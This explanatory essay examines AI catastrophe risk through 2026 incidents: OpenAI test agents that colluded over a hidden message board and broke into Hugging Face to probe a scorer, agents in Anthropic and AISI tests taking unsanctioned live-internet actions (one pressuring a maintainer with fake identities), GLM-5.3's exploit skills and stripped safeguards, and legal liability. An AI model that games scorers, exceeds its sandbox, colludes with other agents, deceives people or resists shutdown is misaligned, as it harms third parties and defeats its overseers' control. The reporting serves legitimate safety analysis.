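Developers can rarely specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so they reward something they can measure. When a system scores well on that measure without doing what its developers wanted, Hendrycks and colleagues call it *proxy gaming*. People do this too. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying for their tails, but residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed, set its boat on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than it would have by racing properly.

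A more capable system would have more ways to cheat and could do more damage in the process. It might also have a reason to resist correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, and so are money and computing power. If the system could also prevent people from stopping it, they couldn't repair their original mistake. The system wouldn't have to hate anyone to do this, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to a person who removes an ant colony from a lawn.

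They describe these mechanisms as more speculative than the other dangers. A program that cheats at a simulated boat race does no real damage and is far from being a system that people can't stop. But in July 2026, agents trying to cheat on a test damaged a real company's security.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had nevertheless communicated through an improvised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents exchanged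 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents on the message board impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check methods, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

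No human intended any of this. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical, but most joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. In a separate summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of their deceptions targeted the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

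People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. Training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating, and an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the test runs, but they decided it didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents took down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, before its security leaders understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

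The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained passwords and other credentials, saw limited internal data, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. This was a serious breach for Hugging Face, but criminals have done far more damage with ordinary ransomware.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators covered and could remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They also had to rely on AI models to read most of the records, and the models made mistakes. But the main findings embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI agrees with them in its own report.

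### Tests that reached real people

The break-in prompted Anthropic to look through the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside contractor. Neither company was watching the tests closely enough to notice.

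In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Nobody at Anthropic or its contractor intended any harm, and Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal. It considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training.

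The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected this but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three isolated cases, but the cases suggest that a model's training, as well as careful configuration, can affect whether it stops.

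In late July the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But these runs weren't independent, because one agent's sustained activity produced most of the cases and later agents reused accounts that it had left behind.

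That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, although it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

Nobody at AISI intended harm either. Its staff allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters to find out what a capable attacker could do. They had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behavior.

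### Learned tactics and poor security

Two writers argue in the Breakthrough Journal that people have read too much into these incidents. They have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they claim no special expertise in AI. They see "little evidence" that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, the agents imitated human hackers because they had learned from human writing, and training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. The writers compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails.

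Much of this matches what OpenAI and Anthropic found. The security expert Bruce Schneier also avoids talk of motives. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), he calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

The essay is less convincing when it says that every prominent incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits. OpenAI traced the message board to May, when an agent left a note asking for a file it needed for a routine training task. Poor security doesn't explain why the agent looked for a way around the restrictions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the company blamed its training of the models as much as its security.

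Even if the authors are right about volition, that doesn't support the necessity claim. A bursting dam has no volition, but it can still drown a town. If the agents had no will and no human wanted the break-in, then it happened without anyone choosing to do harm, which the necessity claim rules out on a catastrophic scale. The authors accept that software needn't be autonomous "to do terrible damage". They think misuse by people deserves more attention than rogue AI systems, and they may be right about which is more likely, but that doesn't rule out a catastrophe without a misuser.

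### Whether an AI system could be the one who chooses

A defender of the view that a catastrophe always needs somebody or something that decides to cause it might say that the agents did choose. On this view, a misaligned AI system could make that decision.

Before joining the attack, some of the agents considered in writing whether it was authorised, then went ahead. Anthropic's research model weighed similar evidence and stopped. These systems appear to have chosen, if choosing means settling on one action after considering reasons for and against it. Nobody has shown that they chose in any sense that requires consciousness or motives of their own.

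Even if the weaker meaning is enough, the agents didn't choose to harm Hugging Face in the way that Aum chose to harm commuters. They wanted information about a scorer, and the harm was a side effect. The same could be true of a far more powerful system that took land or energy for its own purposes and left people to starve. To cover that case, the necessity claim would have to count AI systems as actors and known side effects as choices. By that standard, companies that publish dangerous models knowing that someone will abuse them also choose the harm, which the claim's supporters usually deny.

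The broader claim would also be less useful in practice. People who say that catastrophe needs a malicious person usually want governments to find and deter such people. The threat of prison has no obvious equivalent for an AI system, which might also never leave the company that built it. The broader claim also would not cover gradual disempowerment, in which no particular actor, human or artificial, chooses the outcome.

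### The distance from these incidents to a catastrophe

The three organisations report compromised systems, stolen data and attempted deception, but no injuries. That harm is far below the scale of Bhopal, let alone a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. The incidents show that AI agents can cause unauthorised harm when no human intends it, but not that the harm could become catastrophic.

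For agents to cause a catastrophe, they would have to reach systems that many lives depend on and keep damaging them faster than people could respond. The damage needn't be deliberate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents meant to take down its internal service on 4 July. Similar traffic on a hospital's network might stop doctors from seeing patients' records. But many hospitals would have to fail at once, with no working backup, for this to come close to a catastrophe.

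The evidence on response times is mixed. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended. But Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, two days after they began running code on its servers. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. More capable agents might be harder to stop, but people would also have more warning and better tools.

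It is also unclear whether the agents would have done anything much worse. That question was outside the agreed scope of METR's investigation, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An investigator, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. This opinion is informed, but it goes further than the published findings.

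OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their commercial models would have caught or blocked what happened in their tests. If so, their paying customers are unlikely to see the same behaviour soon. But OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones whose safeguards users can remove, to reach similar abilities before long.

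## GLM-5.3 in 2026, a test of both claims

At the end of August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) published the weights of GLM-5.3, a language model that can find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use such flaws to break in. Z.ai presents the model mainly as a programming tool. No other release has come as close to testing the two claims, because a company gave away a dangerous capability, apparently for commercial reasons, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could then try.

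### From April to October

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the Glasswing defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

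Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, so it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Vetted security partners took part in the testing, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had given a glimpse of what typical attackers would be able to do within months, according to a press article that traeai reposted.

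The two weeks ended on about 28 August, and Z.ai published the weights. By then the Glasswing defenders had been at work for nearly five months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on the 29th. Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems in widely used software and services became public, in what commentators called "Black October".

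### What Z.ai was selling

Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described GLM-5.3 as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense", according to the business publication KrASIA. The model card *GLM-5.3*, a description that Z.ai published with the weights, also puts programming first. It reports a 50% improvement over the previous model, GLM-5.2, on Z.ai's own programming test. Both models have the same base, so all the improvement came from *post-training*, the later stages in which developers train a model on particular kinds of task.

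The card adds that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", though Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true if the company wanted a good tool for security work and got a stronger one than it planned.

Z.ai also argued publicly for openness. In a wire report on the launch, Baptista and Chen say the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them.

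The licence suits a company that wants as many users as possible. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an online guide to the release, anyone may run the model, modify it and build on it. Z.ai also sells access to the model, so the free version may bring it paying customers. The licence adds one condition for companies that sell access to models and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Before any commercial use, they must pass a security review on terms that Z.ai sets. This gives Z.ai some control over whether the largest cloud companies can sell its model in competition with it. The condition does not stop criminals, who are unlikely to have that much revenue or to obey a licence.

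This was ordinary commerce, and nothing in these statements suggests that Z.ai wanted anyone to get hurt. But the company had identified the danger and told the public about it, and it chose to release the weights when it could have kept them private. The release therefore supports the claim that dangerous AI spreads through ordinary business, but it counts against the looser idea that such capabilities spread without anyone choosing to spread them.

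### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months in general capabilities. On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

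CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about level overall with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber tasks it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It was therefore six months behind overall but only roughly four months behind in hacking. A government that relied on the overall figure would have expected the dangerous hacking ability later than it came.

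The American estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3 is again around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The dates give a more direct check. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic announced it 143 days, or 4.7 months, before 28 August. Strictly, the lag starts when a capability first appears, and Anthropic had already spent about a month testing Mythos Preview before announcing it. Counting from the start of that testing gives nearly six months.

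This last calculation assumes that GLM-5.3 really does match Mythos Preview. The tests support that for some tasks and not for others.

### Where GLM-5.3 succeeded and failed

At launch, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws were competitive with those of leading American models, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill, which Anthropic tested in isolated environments. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be due to chance.

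An attacker can keep trying, and at a 12% success rate, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model may succeed on one flaw every time and never on another.

In a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos Preview scored 6% and that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks only about 2% of the time, so the difference between GLM-5.3 and its open rivals is probably real, though it rests on four successes. If it is real, Z.ai can't easily say that someone else had already released the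 same capability, and its decision to release GLM-5.3 made that capability openly available before the next open model would have.

Building an exploit can be very cheap. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, and it combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

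Epoch AI set GLM-5.3 a task closer to a real attack. When developers repair a security flaw, the repair often appears in public code before the update reaches users. During this *patch gap*, an attacker may work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI gave the model a browser version and the public code changes since its release, then left it to find and exploit the flaws by itself. The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that it succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The work took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Anyone with an affected browser who visited the resulting web page could have lost files from their computer.

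New versions of Firefox came out about once a week in that period, so an exploit that took two days to build might have worked for several days before users received the fix. All six attempts succeeded, but the result is less general than it looks because each attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw to escape the part of the browser that isolates web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. However, GLM-5.3 found the flaw independently each time, so other people with the model could have found it too.

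Epoch AI spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome and failed. That was a hundred times the cost of the attack on the other browser, so the state of the target's defences can matter as much as access to the model. The ExploitBench result is consistent with this failure because it concerns one component of Chrome, whereas Epoch AI's attack had to get through every layer of protection. A more capable model might still succeed against Chrome.

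The security firm Irregular tested whole operations, in which building an exploit is only one step. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, move between machines and recover when an approach failed. It completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* also gives a result of 12 out of 12 for leading closed models. The scenarios weren't identical, but differences in difficulty probably don't explain so wide a gap.

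Another security firm, Hacktron, gave several models an exploit for one of the October flaws and measured how long they took to adapt it to a new target. Frontier models took hours, and the open models never succeeded. Hacktron doesn't name the open models in its summary, so GLM-5.3 may not have been among them. The firm expects the gap to narrow.

Some of GLM-5.3's successes may reflect memory more than skill. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find. Code that it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code, which could inflate scores on any benchmark that uses public code. Memory can't explain the Firefox result, because those code changes appeared after Z.ai published the weights.

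Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing single exploits by the end of August, but was well behind the closed models of the autumn at running an attack from beginning to end.

### Safeguards that users can remove

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

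Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. The official version refused nothing in Irregular's 13 scenarios. But Tom's Hardware reports that it refused plainly malicious requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, until Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals. The altered model refused only 6% of the time and could still do most of its normal work.

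Anthropic competes with Z.ai and, as Tom's Hardware points out, was considering selling shares to the public. Its tests therefore deserve some suspicion. But Irregular, Epoch AI and CAISI also found unusual hacking ability in GLM-5.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's tests alone. Tom's Hardware also objects that the altered model needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. That would stop many amateurs from running it at home, though a criminal group could rent the hardware.

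Honest users face a different risk, which is that the model ignores their instructions. In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also broke rules to score well on a test, with much worse results. According to The Straits Times, Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. The newspaper adds that there was no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control, as American agents had.

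A company that publishes a model's weights spreads this tendency along with the skill. Many people who run GLM-5.3 will watch it less closely than OpenAI watched its agents, and even OpenAI missed several warnings. So the release makes it somewhat easier to imagine a catastrophe with no malicious person behind it.

### Black October

The five October problems concerned PHP, a programming language that runs many websites; Brotli, a Google program that decompresses web data; Plex, which people use to stream films from a home computer; GitLab, where programmers store their code; and eMudhra, a company whose certificates let browsers confirm that a website is genuine. Hacktron followed what happened to each. Attackers targeted an older GitLab flaw in the same week.

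| Problem | Repair or block | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | One attempt on 17 October, widespread attempts after disclosure, 24 firewalls compromised in one campaign |
| Brotli | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few public details |
| Plex | Early August | Attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency and relay traffic; no count of victims |
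| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, older flaw | 12 October | Several attempts, one of them against the Alpine Linux project |
| eMudhra's keys | 17 October | None reported |

Defenders found the PHP flaws, the most alarming disclosed that month, with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. Both companies control access to these closed models, and the defenders were using them as intended.

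The attackers were other people, and at least one of them tried to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the disclosure. Amazon recorded the attempt on one of its decoy servers and doesn't know how the attacker knew the details. Somebody may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found the flaws independently, with or without AI.

In the worst confirmed campaign, attackers took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which reported the campaign, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' systems but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. In its account of the month, Hacktron doesn't trace any of the attacks to an open-weight model.

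Black October is therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.3. It is better evidence that defensive work can help attackers for a time, since attackers can learn where to look from every repair and public explanation. The Plex case also fits Chmura's prediction about known flaws. A repair had been available for more than two months, but many owners hadn't installed it, and attacks began about a day after someone published a description of the flaws.

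People chose to carry out these attacks, as the necessity claim implies. But no catastrophe happened in October, so October's events couldn't have refuted the claim. They are a better test of whether a shortage of willing attackers keeps people safe once a capability has spread.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter Interconnects that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold of ability, had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He accepted that a leaked Mythos would have caused more security incidents, but thought it would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger. He added that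 people who feared open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction, and that the evidence so far was against them.

Epoch AI notes that others have drawn similar comfort from GPT-5.5, arguing that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch still led to no cyber catastrophe. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private, so the launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download the model.

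GLM-5.3 is a better comparison in that respect, but it came out nearly five months after the imagined leak. A leak in April would have given attackers and most defenders the same model on the same day. By the end of August, the Glasswing partners had spent months searching important software for flaws. If September was quiet partly because of their work, it doesn't show that April would have been quiet without that work. It is unclear how much the head start helped, because the figure of 10,000 counts flaws the partners found, many of which other people may not have fixed.

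After Black October, Lambert (2026) partly retreated in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote on 30 October that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he isn't a security expert. He expected an expensive change that would force companies to maintain software in a new way, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people who had spoken of a new era of instability.

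He still thinks some prominent people exaggerated. His examples include the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic, which wrote that the fallout from wider access "could be severe". Anthropic's statement is much weaker than Wiblin's, and two months of GLM-5.3 are too few to show that it was wrong.

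Lambert also mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, linking to a TechCrunch story whose URL refers to hackers "suspected of stealing billions". He considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new harm because thieves have been robbing that industry for years. A confirmed loss of more than $1 billion would still pass Casper's threshold for a major attack. But it would bear on this dispute only if investigators found that the thieves had relied on an AI model, and its relevance would also depend on which model they used.

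### Why there wasn't more damage

By the end of October, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for about nine weeks, and no disaster had followed. There could be several reasons for this, with different implications for the next year.

Few people want to kill strangers, but many were willing to break into computers. Attackers tried the PHP flaws widely and were attacking Plex servers almost as soon as the details were public. The lack of people who want to kill can explain why nobody is known to have used the October flaws to shut down hospitals, but not why so few of the PHP attacks succeeded.

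Hacktron attributes those failures to a technical obstacle. An exploit for the PHP flaws that works on one server rarely works on the next, so an attacker has to adapt it each time. The cloud security firm Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. Frontier models can adapt the exploit in hours, but a criminal who uses one has to get past its developer's safeguards and monitoring, and the open models that Hacktron tested couldn't do it at all. This is the best-supported explanation for the PHP case, but also the least comforting, because the obstacle may be temporary. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applies, open models will be able to do this work between February and May 2027, or earlier if the frontier models in Hacktron's test had already been available for some time.

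Fast repairs helped in some places. Chrome blocked eMudhra's eight weak keys within two hours of the report. According to Wiz's data, the number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable at the end of it. Many people don't realise that products such as firewalls contain PHP. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might have the flaws. It had confirmed that 144 had a repair and 218 were vulnerable, and was still investigating another 354.

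Nine weeks may also be too short to tell. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, building the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce expertise, but attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Lambert makes the same point about the Firefox attack, which needed a victim to visit the attacker's page. If AI has mainly sped up exploit writing, the effects could take months to show, and some victims may not yet know they have been hacked.

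Poor attribution can explain only why no attacks have been traced to GLM-5.3, not why there has been no disaster. A criminal who runs the model on his own machine leaves no record with Z.ai, so it may have had a part in the October attacks without anyone being able to show it. But if a hospital system or a power grid had stopped working, that would have been obvious whichever model the attackers used.

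The coming months should help distinguish these explanations. If the capability gap was the main obstacle, successful break-ins should rise soon after an open model can adapt exploits, even if the number of would-be attackers stays the same. If repairs were the main protection, the damage should stay concentrated in equipment that nobody updates. If a lack of intent prevents the worst attacks, theft and spying could grow greatly while destructive attacks remain rare.

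## Who is responsible when a lawful product is misused

If someone used GLM-5.3 to shut down a hospital, they would clearly be responsible, but it is less clear whether Z.ai would share the responsibility. The necessity claim is only that a catastrophe requires someone to choose it. Its supporters may think Z.ai would not be responsible because the attacker's choice came last, but they would need a further argument to show that a later choice clears everyone who acted earlier.

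### The last free choice

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the best-known argument of this kind in 1959. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) explains that they began with how people ordinarily talk about causes. A fire needs oxygen, but people say a short circuit or a dropped cigarette caused it. They pick out something abnormal or something a person did.

Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal link between earlier conduct and the harm if the person acting intends to exploit the situation the earlier conduct created. This holds even if the act was likely. A criminal who downloads a published model to attack a hospital fits this description well.

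Critics objected that Hart and Honoré had relied on their own sense of how people speak. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic, calls judges' appeals to common sense "vacuous camouflage". Summers replies that later psychology experiments broadly support the two principles, though they need refining. But he reads the theory as an explanation of how judges reason, not a justification. Most people calling the criminal "the cause" wouldn't settle who should pay the hospital. Hart and Honoré also treated giving someone an opportunity to do harm as a separate matter, so their rule doesn't automatically clear a careless supplier.

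### Crimes that a careful person would expect

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so harm someone to whom they owed that care. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, a third person's act doesn't excuse careless conduct if the chance of that act is what made the conduct careless, even if the act is a crime. Without this rule, a guard who fell asleep could always be excused because the burglar chose to break in. The rule conflicts with a simple reading of Hart and Honoré.

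*Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of the English case *Dorset Yacht* (1970). Young offenders on a supervised seaside outing damaged some yachts, and the House of Lords held that the government department in charge of them could be liable. The offenders' behaviour was rather predictable. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought their act had to be very likely for the department to be liable, which is a stricter test than foreseeability.

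For AI, the answer depends on whether the court considers the acts of one user or of all users together. In the earlier example of a model with 100 million users, someone will almost certainly attempt an attack within a year, even though any particular user is almost certainly harmless. For published weights, it makes more sense to consider all the users together, because the publisher makes one decision for all of them.

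A company can foresee a crime and still act reasonably. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. He wrote this as B < PL, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose releasing a product creates a 1% chance of an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million. Extra testing that halves the risk is worth $50 million, so a careful company would pay $20 million for it but needn't pay $80 million. In practice nobody knows *P*, and a court would probably rely heavily on what similar companies do.

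### Two Supreme Court cases

American courts apply a more demanding test when a victim accuses a business of helping a criminal. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, where a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms and had recommended its posts to likely sympathisers.

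A federal statute allows victims to sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. The Court interpreted it using an earlier case, *Halberstam v. Welch*, in which a woman who had handled the paperwork for her partner's burglaries for years was held liable when he killed a man during one. *Halberstam* requires that someone commit a wrongful act that causes injury, that the defendant be generally aware of playing a role in wrongdoing, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. A plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa.

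The family met the first two requirements but not the third. They didn't allege that ISIS had planned this attack on the platforms, or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from other users. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, comparing the platforms to email and cell phones. It left room for liability where help is so pervasive and deliberate that it supports every crime a group commits. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* points out that the Court also avoided a companion case's question about Section 230, a law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post.

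Two years later the Court applied similar reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought from American dealers and took across the border. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers, but Mexico tried to use an exception. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the exception applies when a manufacturer knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation is a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for legal responsibility. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

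The Court again ruled unanimously for the businesses. Justice Elena Kagan had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew of them, but Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the manufacturers took part in those sales and wanted them to succeed. She wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to control (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that Mexico hadn't tied its claims to particular violations. She thought Mexico was really complaining about practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit, according to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (2025).

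The Court didn't decide whether the manufacturers' conduct was a proximate cause of the violence in Mexico. The ruling also left gun manufacturers open to some claims, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates. A manufacturer that deliberately helped a particular dealer sell to traffickers could still be found liable.

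### Why a careless supplier needn't be an accomplice

A supplier that is not an accomplice to a crime can still be liable for negligence or under product liability law. Aiding and abetting makes one person responsible for another's wrong, so it requires something close to a shared purpose. Negligence depends on the supplier's own conduct, and a company can be careless about a crime it does not want to happen. Product liability depends on whether the product's design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate.

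In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (Mexico)*, Celis (2025) reports that Mexico originally sued for negligence, public nuisance and defective condition. The Court never decided whether those claims were valid. Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because the gun statute blocked its other claims, and that statute doesn't cover AI.

Someone who sues an AI developer still has to show that the developer owed the victim a duty. In *Taamneh* the family couldn't identify any duty to cut off customers who used the platforms for crime. A developer may also rely on Section 230, though a chatbot writes its own answers rather than mostly carrying other people's posts, as a social network does.

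### Three developers and one attack

Suppose that a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a group of hospitals, and the hospitals sue its developer.

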